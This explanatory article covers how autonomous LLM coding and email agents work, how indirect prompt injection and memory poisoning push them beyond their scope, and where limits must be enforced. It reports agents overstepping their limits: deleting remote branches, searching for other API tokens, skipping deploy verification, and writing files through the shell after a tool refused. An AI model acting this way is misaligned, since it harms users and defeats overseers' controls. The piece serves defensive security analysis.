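# Scope and permission limits of autonomous LLM agents, and how injected content erodes them

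## How an agent acts, remembers and takes instructions

An autonomous LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task over many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. The best-known examples are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which read and edit files on a developer's machine, run commands there and fetch web pages. Other agents handle email and calendars.

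A language model takes a sequence of tokens (whole numbers that stand for fragments of text) and produces a probability distribution over the next token. Sampling repeatedly from that distribution produces more text, but the model on its own does not act, take instructions or remember anything from one run to the next. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and traces four additions that turned the text predictor into a system that acts: a loop in which the model's output selects the next action, a fixed interface to outside tools, storage that outlives a session, and installable packages of instructions and code. Developers made these additions between 2022 and 2026, one product feature at a time.

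An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, executes the actions the model requests and stores state between steps. This division matters for any question about limits because the model chooses actions that only the harness can carry out. If the model outputs a command to delete a file, the file isn't deleted until the harness runs the command.

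### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how Codex handles a request such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. In Codex, the context starts with a system message, definitions of the available tools and general instructions for the model. Next come a description of the sandbox that restricts shell commands, any standing instructions the harness finds in the user's files, and the name of the current folder. The user's request comes last and is the only part the user has just typed.

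The harness sends the context to the model. If the model responds with a message for the user, the turn ends. Its output may instead contain a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. The tool call is only text, in this case the name of the shell tool and a command that prints the README. The harness reads that text, applies whatever checks it has, runs the command, and appends both the request and the command's output to the context. Then it queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a closing message, and the main product of such a long turn is usually the edited files rather than the message.

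Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, a study of twelve harnesses, write this cycle as a pair of equations. Slightly simplified, they are:

T(i) = M(C(i))

C(i+1) = C(i) plus the results of T(i)

Here i counts the rounds of the loop, with i = 0 reserved for launch. C(i) is the context at round i. M is the model, treated as a function from a context to an output. T(i) is the set of tool calls in that output, which is empty when the model has finished. "Plus" means that the harness adds the results to the existing text, though it may keep only part of a long result. The full version also gives M the list of available tools, and it makes the results depend on the environment, meaning the files and services that the tools touch, so the same command can return different text an hour later.

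In the equations, M's only input is the context (and the tool list, which is also text), so anything that influences the agent's next action must do so through that text. Codex, for example, resends the whole conversation at every round and doesn't rely on the server to keep a record of earlier requests. Results also accumulate in the context, so a web page that the agent fetched at round 3 is normally still part of the model's input at round 30, long after the agent has finished with it.

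Tools vary between agents. Codex comes with a shell, a planning tool and web search, and users can connect more through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. Many harnesses also let an agent start a sub-agent, a second agent that runs the same loop with a fresh context to do part of the task.

### Roles, and why they remain text

A harness divides the context into messages and gives each one a role. OpenAI (2024) defined the main roles in an early specification of how its models should behave. A developer message, formerly called a system message, comes from whoever built the application. A user message carries input from the person using the application, or serves as a catch-all for data the application supplies. An assistant message is the model's own earlier output, and a tool message is the output of a program. The application,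 not the model, sets each message's role.

Providers divide messages into different roles. OpenAI now separates system from developer messages, for a total of five roles. Anthropic's interface has only two, user and assistant, with separate fields for the system text and for tool results, and Google's is similar. Three roles are usually enough to follow an argument about agents: system for the rules of the provider or developer, user for requests, and tool for whatever comes back from the outside world.

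OpenAI trains its models to resolve conflicts between messages by role. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and tool messages, and the models are trained to follow a lower-ranked message only where it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If a tool result contains malicious instructions, the model should ignore them.

Before the model runs, software flattens the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing the role attached to each stretch of text. The model has no separate input for instructions. The markers affect the output only because of training, which makes behaviour more or less likely but doesn't rule anything out. Unlike a file system, which can refuse a write whatever the program is trying to achieve, a role marker can't block anything. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accordingly says in *Prompt injection is not SQL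 injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues go further and write that the model cannot tell its different inputs apart. That seems too strong for models trained to rank their inputs, but nothing guarantees the ranking, which is enough to make prompt injection possible.

A model trained to disregard every instruction in a tool result would make a poor assistant. A user who asks an agent to resolve a bug report wants it to roughly follow the requests in the report, and an agent also needs to follow the build steps in a README. The model has to judge from wording and circumstances which requests in a text serve the user's purpose, and it makes that judgement by the same process that produces the rest of its output.

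A message's role also doesn't reliably show who wrote it, because it records only where the harness put the text. In Codex, the standing instructions and the description of the local environment arrive as user messages, although the user typed neither into the conversation. Claude Code runs several commands at launch that report on the project's version history. Li, Cui and colleagues found that it places the output, including the five most recent commit messages, at the level of the system prompt. Any contributor whose change the project has accepted may have written those messages.

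### The kinds of memory item

A new session, meaning a fresh launch of the agent, starts with an empty conversation. Anything the agent appears to remember is text that a harness stored and loaded again. Each such text is a memory item. The four common kinds differ in who writes them and when the harness loads them.

**Notes files** generally load at the start of every session. Anthropic's documentation describes two kinds in Claude Code. People write CLAUDE.md files, which contain a project's build commands and conventions or one person's preferences for all projects. A CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder loads only when the agent works with another file in that folder. The model writes the other kind, called "auto memory", selecting corrections and preferences likely to be useful later. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory index file, whichever comes first.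 Longer notes are in separate topic files, which load only when the model opens them.

The text of a CLAUDE.md file reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic calls this text "context, not enforced configuration" and does not promise that the model will follow it strictly. The company recommends a hook for any rule that must hold whatever the model does. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop.

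**Retrieved records** load when they match the task at hand. The harness keeps them in a searchable store that may be far larger than any context. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares five such memory systems, runs them all through the same cycle. Before a session, the memory system searches the store using the user's request as the query, and the harness puts the records it finds in front of the request. After the session, the memory system receives a transcript, including tool results, and updates the store. It seldom keeps the transcript verbatim. Mem0 extracts separate facts, A-MEM writes linked notes, and Graphiti builds a graph of entities and their relations. A record may therefore share few words with the email or web page it came from.

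**Session summaries** exist because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one query, and a long conversation eventually fills it. The harness then compacts the conversation, replacing the accumulated messages with a shorter list. Bolin reports that in an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary on the user's command. Codex now compacts automatically at a set limit, and the new list includes an encrypted item that a person cannot read. Summaries made by compaction load immediately, during the session. Others load in the next session, when Codex reads a file of summarised memories from the user's home folder at launch.

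After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk, so instructions in that file survive intact, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may disappear. In a long session, "don't touch the release branch" therefore gives less protection if the user types it at the start of the conversation than if it is written in that file.

**Skill files** load in stages. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, such as filling in PDF forms, often with scripts. As Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt at startup. The model opens the full instructions only if it finds the skill relevant, and other files in the folder only as it needs them. People write and share most skills, but some agents, such as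 OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, can create their own or install new ones from the web while they work.

Li, Cui and colleagues offer a useful scheme for comparing all these items. They describe each source of context by its text, the role under which the text enters, and its reach: one session, one project, or every project of the same user. An ordinary tool result has the lowest role in OpenAI's ranking and lasts for one session. A personal notes file enters under a higher role in every session the user starts, whatever the project.

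### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though it comes from a source with no authority to give instructions. If the model reads such text but does not follow it, the text is only an attempted injection.

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker. Users of early chatbots found wordings that made a model drop its content restrictions or reveal the developer's hidden instructions. A user has the right to ask the model for things, but not to cancel the developer's rules, which is what a direct injection does.

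Indirect prompt injection dates from early 2023, when companies had begun to connect chatbots to search engines and email. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) noted that people had so far assumed the attacker types into the chat. They considered an attacker who instead places instructions in material that the application is likely to retrieve. The user is then innocent, and the attacker needs no access to the user's machine or the model. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so for a model with tools, processing an untrusted document is close to running an untrusted program.

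They backed this with demonstrations against Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, against code-completion tools, and against applications they had built. In one case, the Bing sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They also listed other routes: an email that an assistant processes on arrival, a comment in imported code, or a snippet that a user copies from a website and pastes into the chat. These qualitative demonstrations on 2023 systems established that the attack was possible, but they don't measure how often it would succeed against a current model.

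Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website treats a visitor's input as part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, which is why the NCSC regards the underlying problem as more fundamental. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw that injected text could cause an application to copy it into memory, so that it returns in later sessions. This attack is now called memory poisoning.

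### An invented example: the project assistant

In this invented example, Ruth maintains a small open-source library that converts dates between calendars. An agent called the project assistant helps her. Its harness gives it tools to read issues on the project's public tracker, read email sent to the project's address, read and edit files in one repository, and run the tests in a shell on Ruth's machine.

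The assistant also keeps a notes file, which the harness loads in full as a user message each time the assistant starts. Ruth wrote the first few lines, and the assistant adds others when it learns something it may need again. The file now contains the command that runs the tests, a reminder that new changelog entries go under the heading "Unreleased", and Ruth's preference for short commit messages.

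Ruth starts a session this morning and asks the assistant to fix a failing test for leap years and update the changelog. At round 1 the context consists of the system message, the tool definitions, the notes file and her request, all written by Ruth, her assistant or the harness's developer. Issues and emails will enter later, as tool results, if the model calls for them. Anyone with an account on the tracker can open an issue, and anyone who knows the project's address can send it an email.

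## What it means for an agent's scope to be bounded

Ruth has asked the project assistant to fix a failing test for leap years and update the changelog. Whether the assistant stays within its limits depends on which kind of limit is meant. Discussions of agents often confuse what an agent can technically do, what its harness permits, what it can bring about through permitted actions, and what the user authorised.

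### Ability, permission, authority and scope

The assistant runs tests in a shell on Ruth's machine, under her user account. The shell can run any command her account is allowed to run, so the assistant is technically able to delete her photographs. Suppose Ruth configures the harness to refuse all edits outside the repository and all shell commands except the one that runs the tests. If the model outputs a command to delete the photographs, the harness won't run it. The assistant's permissions, meaning the actions that an enforcement mechanism allows it to take directly, are now much narrower than its abilities.

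The assistant can still delete the photographs. It may edit test files and run the test command, which executes whatever code those files contain, so it can write a test that deletes them and then run it. The harness permits both steps, although Ruth never gave permission to delete anything outside the repository.

An agent's authority is everything it can bring about through its permitted actions, including indirect effects like this one. Miller's 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*, explains the difference between permission and authority with two programs called Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to the Unix password file. Bob doesn't, but he can send messages to Alice, who writes any text he requests to the file, so Bob has authority to write to it. His authority depends partly on the arrangement of permissions and partly on Alice's behaviour, which a list of permissions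 leaves out. On Ruth's machine, the test runner has Alice's role. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions to replace Miller's informal ones.

Scope is the set of action sequences that the person in charge has authorised for a task, including limits on resources, time and quantity. Ruth asked the assistant to fix a test failure. The assistant has permission to edit any file in the repository, so it could get rid of the failure by deleting the test, but that would be outside its scope. An action can also be in scope but not permitted. If Ruth asks the assistant to publish a release, she has authorised something that her harness will block.

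Ruth might want to know in advance what the assistant could bring about. Miller compares several ways of estimating this and arranges three of the sets in a chain:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. EA, eventual authority, is what a program will be able to cause as the system runs. It is infeasible to compute because it depends on how every program involved behaves. TA is an estimate from the map of permissions alone, and it assumes that any program able to pass an effect along might do so. TA is easy to compute and safe, since any effect missing from TA is also missing from EA, but it rules out many harmless arrangements. BA takes account of how some of the programs behave, which makes it tighter than TA but still safe. Checking only current permissions is simpler than any of these but unsafe, because it would show that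 Bob cannot write to the password file even if he could cause the write through another program.

Miller recommends reasoning about a program's behaviour only when one has grounds to rely on that program. There are few grounds to rely on a language model, since its training doesn't guarantee how it will behave. It seems wiser to assume the worst about the model's choices and rely only on the ordinary programs around it.

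### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard advice for narrowing what a program can do is the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. It is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, which they thought served better as warnings than as absolute rules.

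Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, point out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. With "cp", the user types two file names. The program receives only the names and has to open the files itself, so it must run with the power to open any file the user might name. With "cat", the user redirects the input and output, and the shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. On an ordinary Unix system, cat still runs with all the user's authority, but it could do this job with access to only those two files.

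An agent's shell tool resembles cp, because the model supplies file names and the shell looks them up with all of Ruth's power to open files. A tool that can edit only one file, chosen in advance, would resemble cat. When an agent has both kinds of tool, least privilege has to cover which one it uses as well as what it was originally granted. Agents do sometimes choose the more powerful one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a deploy command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with a flag that skips verification.

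Users also grant agents more permission than a task needs. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users had, for convenience, set up rules that approved all shell commands or whole script interpreters. Claude Code's auto mode drops such rules when a user switches it on, because they let the agent run arbitrary code. The deploy case comes from an internal log of misbehaviour, so it shows that agents take more privilege than they need, but not how often.

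The cp program uses ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines this as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. A Unix program that asks to open a file presents no credential for that request. The system allows or denies the request based on the account the program runs under. The program therefore cannot indicate whom it is asking for, which causes trouble when it works for more than one party.

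*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and the engineers had given it a licence to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open that file for output because of its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

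In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the licence. Checking for sensitive file names would not have helped much, since SYSX held other sensitive files and might gain more. The engineers instead gave the compiler a way to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for two parties and could not keep their authority separate. He favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise access to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file.

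An agent that reads outside text is a deputy of this kind. Suppose a stranger opens an issue on Ruth's tracker and writes that the leap-year fix also requires a change to the release settings. The stranger has no right to edit the repository, but the assistant does, and if it follows the suggestion it will make the change using Ruth's permissions. Capabilities would help here because, if Ruth's request gave the assistant references only to the date module, its tests and the changelog, it could not open the release settings file.

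But the stranger could still influence what the assistant writes in the files it can open. A model can mix up two sources of authority, as Hardy's compiler did, but it can also mistake data for instructions. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from confused-deputy attacks and relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can affect trusted results. Ensuring that integrity is the harder part of the problem for agents that read strangers' text.

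### The dimensions of a bound

A rule that the assistant "may use the shell" limits very little, because nearly everything depends on the command. A useful bound has to say more. For Ruth's task it might look like this:

| Dimension | Possible bound | Action outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read issues, edit files, run tests | Reading the project's email |
| Arguments and resources | The date module, its tests and the changelog | Editing the release settings |
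| Destinations | The repository on Ruth's machine | Posting the code to a public sharing site |
| Time | This session, until noon at the latest | Resuming the work tomorrow |
| Quantity | At most twenty test runs | A twenty-first run |
| Delegation | Sub-agents only within the same limits | Starting a sub-agent that can read email |

Some of these limits are much older than LLM agents. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a user who wants a file to be accessible only on weekdays between nine and four, and another who wants people to see the average of the values in a file but not the values themselves. Standard file permissions couldn't express either rule, so the user had to write a program that controlled all access to the file and applied the rule.

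Miller describes a program of this type for limiting access in time. Alice wants to give Bob revocable access to Carol, a third program. She gives him a forwarder that passes his messages to Carol only while a switch is on, and she keeps the switch. When Alice turns it off, Bob loses his authority over Carol, but a list of permissions looks the same because he still has permission to call the forwarder. Ruth could limit the assistant's access to her project's email with a forwarder that stops working at noon.

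Delegation creates a separate problem by changing who appears to be giving the orders. Anthropic notes that inside a sub-agent, the parent agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task in it looks fully authorised. If the assistant wrongly decides to rewrite the release settings and hands that job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's context may not show that Ruth never asked for it.

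### Why scope is a set of sequences

Even a detailed list of permitted tool calls can leave out limits on their order. Suppose the assistant may read a private file, written r, and post to the web, written p. Ruth lets it post and then read the file, but not read the file and then post, because the post could contain what it has read. The scope she sets therefore includes the sequences (r), (p) and (p, r) but excludes (r, p).

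A rule that judges each action on its own cannot allow (p, r) while forbidding (r, p). To allow (p, r), it must allow both p and r, so it also allows (r, p). If it forbids either action, it also forbids sequences that Ruth is happy with.

The number of steps between the two actions matters little, because the file's text normally stays in the context. Enforcing Ruth's scope requires some record of earlier calls. Engineers call rules that use such a record stateful policies. Limits on quantity also require a record, since the twenty-first test run may use the same command as the first.

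Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a version of this problem under the heading "putting strings on information". A tax adviser needs to know a client's income but shouldn't pass it on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They wrote that computer systems able to impose such conditions were rare and their mechanisms incomplete. One of these systems, ADEPT, tracked the classification levels of all the data used to create a file and gave the file the highest of those levels.

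The best-known rule about combining an agent's capabilities is that no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside all at once. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The untrusted content can carry an attacker's instruction to collect the private data and send it out. This form of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

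*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated attack-testing services, includes a shopping agent that has all three. It can see a customer's account and order details, it encounters product reviews, and it can send email. Each of these abilities has an ordinary use in a shop. The attacker is a third-party seller who can submit a review and wants the agent to email him the customer's details. The benchmark determines the result by checking the outgoing email for actual customer data rather than relying on the agent's account of what it disclosed.

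What counts as "outside" depends on the data. In another scenario from Zhou and colleagues, an assistant on an enterprise platform learns client information in a private conversation with an administrator. The attacker, an ordinary member of a group chat, tries to make the assistant post the information there. Posting it would be a breach even if the data stayed on the platform.

A developer can easily overlook one of the three ingredients. Ruth's assistant reads the project's inbox, which contains private messages and can receive mail from strangers. It has no tool for sending anything, but a test it writes could open a network connection unless something blocks it. Its authority would then include outside communication, even though its list of tools doesn't. An assistant that reads and answers email has all three ingredients from the start, so its developer can't follow the rule without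 removing part of the product.

The rule also covers only data theft. One of the applications Zhou and colleagues chose helps operators manage clusters of servers. It must read event messages to diagnose faults, but it must not treat them as permission to change access rights. An attacker who caused such a change would do harm even if no data left the system.

### Permissions spread over several agents

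Dividing permissions among agents doesn't solve the problem if the agents can influence one another. Suppose Ruth adds a second agent, which publishes a new version of the library whenever the changelog gains an entry. The assistant still has no permission to publish, but it can now cause a release by editing the changelog.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations across a company. Two agents meet if one can write to a resource that the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root and divisions and departments below it. For actions a and b on different resources, the distance between them is

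d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with D = 0 for the whole company, and F is a sensitivity weight between 1 and 2. The distance is largest between sensitive resources whose smallest shared unit is the whole company.

In the analysis, an arrow runs from agent U to agent V if they meet and the distance between some action of U and some action of V reaches a threshold the company has chosen. For agents that meet through a shared resource, only U's writes and V's reads count. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

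In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes a market-risk report in the finance division and puts evidence into a review queue. A second agent reads that queue, can read a deployment policy in the engineering division, and writes decisions that control the release of a resource to the first agent. The first agent can't approve anything, but it supplies evidence to the agent that decides on its access. Finance and engineering belong to the same unit at depth 1, and the weight is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. This equals the example's threshold, so the arrow counts.

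Parisel calls this pattern decision manipulation. He also flags an approver that can influence the agent whose access it controls, and chains of influence that join domains company policy keeps separate. A system satisfies least autonomy if none of these patterns occurs, the company has explicitly allowed every arrow, and no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance. Least privilege, by comparison, concerns one identity and the resources it can access directly.

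The theory is illustrated with an invented company and includes no measurements, so it is unknown whether using it would reveal dangerous arrangements better than a simpler review. Its arrows represent possible influence, and many will turn out to be harmless. A less obvious weakness is that a genuine meeting below the threshold gets no arrow, so the graph, unlike Miller's TA, can miss things that the agents could bring about together.

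### Going beyond scope with no attacker

An agent can exceed its scope without reading any malicious content. Anthropic has published several cases adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's version history). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the branches on the local machine.

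In another case, the user said "cancel my job". The agent queried a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. A third agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Such a token may well work, which would give the agent permission in the technical sense, but whoever put it there could have intended it for a different task.

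The token search is fairly clearly outside scope, because a request to do a task doesn't normally include a request to hunt for credentials. The other two cases are harder, since the user didn't specify which branches or which job. Anthropic applies a strict rule in such cases and treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise a batch deletion.

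Taken literally, this rule would make agents nearly useless. Ruth didn't say which files to open or which lines to change, and she wants the assistant to work that out. Anthropic doesn't apply the rule to everything either. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without this check, on the grounds that reads change nothing and users can review the edits through version control. A more workable rule would let a request authorise the ordinary, reversible steps towards its goal, but require explicit approval for destructive steps and steps that affect other people. Judging what a user has approved remains difficult. When the classifier that Anthropic uses as an automatic approver lets a dangerous action through, it has usually misjudged what the user approved.

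Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. Anthropic attributes several real incidents to this, including the upload of an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and attempted migrations on a production database. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Prompt injection can redirect the agent towards an attacker's goal. A misaligned model might also pursue a goal of its own. Writing before the summer of 2026, Anthropic said it did not see this in practice. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations.

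Of the four causes, only prompt injection needs an attacker. A filter that searches incoming text for malicious instructions would not have stopped the agent that set out to delete remote branches, because that agent was acting on a vague request from its user. A limit on deleting remote branches would apply whether the agent was overeager, mistaken, hijacked or misaligned, as long as the agent could not bypass it.

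## Where a limit has to be enforced to hold

Suppose Ruth wants the project assistant never to change a file outside the repository. She could write that rule in the notes file, rely on the file-editing tool to reject other paths, have the harness run a hook that inspects every tool call, or have the operating system confine the assistant's processes to one folder. All four express the same limit, but some are much easier to get around than others.

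The usual test for such mechanisms comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Designers of the computers then on sale had assumed that violations would be accidental, so their controls guarded against errors rather than attacks. A hostile user who could write programs might alter the operating system and switch the controls off. Every known "tiger team" hired to break into a system had succeeded, and Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would not show that the system was secure.

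A reference monitor counters this threat by checking every access that a program makes to a resource. It must be non-bypassable, so that no access avoids the check; tamper-proof, so that the program it controls cannot alter it; and verifiable, which means small and simple enough for someone to show that it works correctly. These three criteria apply to the mechanism and not to the rule it enforces, so a monitor that meets them all will still enforce a badly chosen rule.

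### A sentence in the prompt

If Ruth writes her limit in the notes file, it enters the context along with the issues, emails and test results that the assistant reads. The model decides how to act on it, and no program checks the resulting tool call against the limit. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues conclude that such a rule fails all three criteria: the model may not follow it, injected text in the same context can override it, and nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will respond to it.

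Agents seem especially bad at following rules that require them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports a test of whether four coding agents followed the rules that open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. The agents sometimes followed rules that add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI. In the base runs, no agent ever followed a rule that required it to refuse the work or hand it over to a person.

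This is partly because the rule often never entered the context. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. But even when the researchers quoted the prohibition word for word, three of the agents never refused, and the fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, refused in only 10% of runs. This suggests that written limits on scope are unreliable, since most of them are requests for restraint.

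Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how well a written list of permitted tools stops agents from choosing other tools. Each of the 200 tasks gave an agent a reason to use a tool that belonged to another department. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to issue a refund. Without guidance, three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the prompt named the permitted tools and forbade all others, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

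These rates probably overstate the problem, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool on every task. In a separate trial without that requirement, Haiku made no tool call for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. Also, none of the three models is a leading one today. The experiment does show that the same sentence can work well with one model and poorly with another, and that Ruth couldn't tell from the sentence alone whether it would work with hers.

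### Written rules and built-in denials

Claude Code also offers deny rules. A developer enters a pattern in a settings file, and the harness refuses any tool call that matches it, regardless of what led the model to make the call. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) investigated how many of the security rules that developers write in prose have a counterpart in such settings.

Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files through GitHub's code search. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never", and a language model marked 870 of them as security rules. The model also judged whether Claude Code has a built-in control that could enforce each rule without extra code. These controls included deny rules, sandbox settings and rules that make the harness ask the user first, but not hooks, mainly because a developer has to program them.

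Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 of these lines and sentences. The strict standard required a control to cover the action, its target, any condition and who must approve it. By that standard, an estimated 4.4% of the rules had a matching control (95% interval 2.6% to 6.7%). The model's estimate was 16.6%, but its instructions were to count doubtful cases as matches, and only about a third of its matches agreed with the practitioners' agreed labels.

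A deny rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials", one of the rules in the files, because it names a particular command. No built-in control can enforce another of the rules, "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and paths and don't read what is in a commit. Conditional rules are also hard to enforce, because a pattern can block the publication of a package but can't allow it only when a release is due. Emphatic wording doesn't indicate whether a rule has a matching control. In the model's labels, coverage was 23% for rules with "never" and 7% for rules with "must", with wide and overlapping intervals.

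A control can enforce Ruth's ban on edits outside the repository, but not a rule against deleting a test to remove a failure, because whether a deletion is legitimate depends on the reason for it.

Yan's study measures which controls exist, not how often agents break the remaining rules or whether developers had switched the available controls on. The extraction method found about two-thirds of the security rules in a file, and most of the repositories were recent and little known. On a second collection of files, the model's estimate rose to 25.1%, which is still a minority. A rule without a matching control can still help. Yan cites a review reporting that removing one sentence about the declared scope raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

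### Agents compared with operating systems

Li and colleagues started from operating-system textbooks rather than papers about agents, which let them record protections that agents lack altogether. They listed 116 mechanisms in 19 groups, such as files, networking and identity, and looked for an agent counterpart to each in product documentation, source code and the research literature.

They found that 11 mechanisms carried over essentially intact. Another 26 are degraded, because protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route bypasses. Fourteen work differently in agents. Resuming a session, for example, restores its text but not its live state. The remaining 65 are missing, including privilege levels inside the agent, transactions that can undo a half-finished change, and resource quotas. Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections: hooks, separate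 address spaces, virtual machines and sandboxes. All four act at the boundary between the agent and its host.

The count of 65 gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege level, so it doesn't measure danger. Li and colleagues based 84 of the 116 verdicts solely on their own analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms in experiments. The results matched the analysis for 16 of them, led to a more precise description of seven, and changed two verdicts from missing to degraded. If the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing. But Li and colleagues chose the 25 partly because the documentation left them unclear, so the rate may not apply to the others.

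The thirteen experiments covered Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run took place in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with no internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of the model's behavior. In others, a real model generated the calls, usually in five runs per setting. Li and colleagues judged the results from the state of the container because tool output can mislead, as when one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

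All the real-model runs used one model, gpt-6.1-sol, and were non-interactive, with the task given on the command line. Even when something happened in five runs out of five, the 95% interval for its true rate extends down to 57%. The experiments are good evidence that a given product version has a route around a limit, but weak evidence of how often agents take it.

### A check inside one tool

Gemini CLI's file tool contains a check of the kind Ruth might rely on. Before a write, the tool's own code determines whether the path the model supplies is inside the project folder. In the experiments, the tool refused outside paths even in bypass mode, the most permissive setting, and symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) did not get around the check.

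The check doesn't cover the shell. In bypass mode, a shell command could write to the same outside path in all three products. In all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI's model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The model received each refusal as an ordinary tool result and went on to finish the task another way. In the stricter modes, Claude Code's approval prompt and Codex CLI's operating-system sandbox stopped the write.

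Li and colleagues conclude that individual tools check access, but the process (the running program) through which they all act does not. They found the same pattern for network access. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the requested host, but a shell command could reach an internal host under Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. In tests with a real model, Codex CLI's agent did this in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, although the product would have allowed it.

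Deny rules can have similar gaps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects reports of problems with coding agents, several of them about Claude Code. In one report, the agent read files in a forbidden credentials folder by using a different tool from the one the rule named. In another, a rule on shell commands blocked relative paths but not absolute ones. These reports don't show how common such gaps are, and developers may since have fixed some of them. Still, a match in Yan's sense is not enough, because the pattern also has to cover every way of writing the action.

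Handing work to a sub-agent did not narrow permissions. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. Ruth's noon deadline would depend on where the assistant gets the time. A forged date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock, but when a tool returned a forged time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. A harness that read the clock itself and ended the session at noon would avoid this problem.

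### A hook on every tool call

A single hook can cover all tools. Before running a call, the harness passes the tool's name and arguments to the hook, where the developer's code decides whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user. Because this code runs outside the model, text in the context cannot override its decision unless the code itself consults a model.

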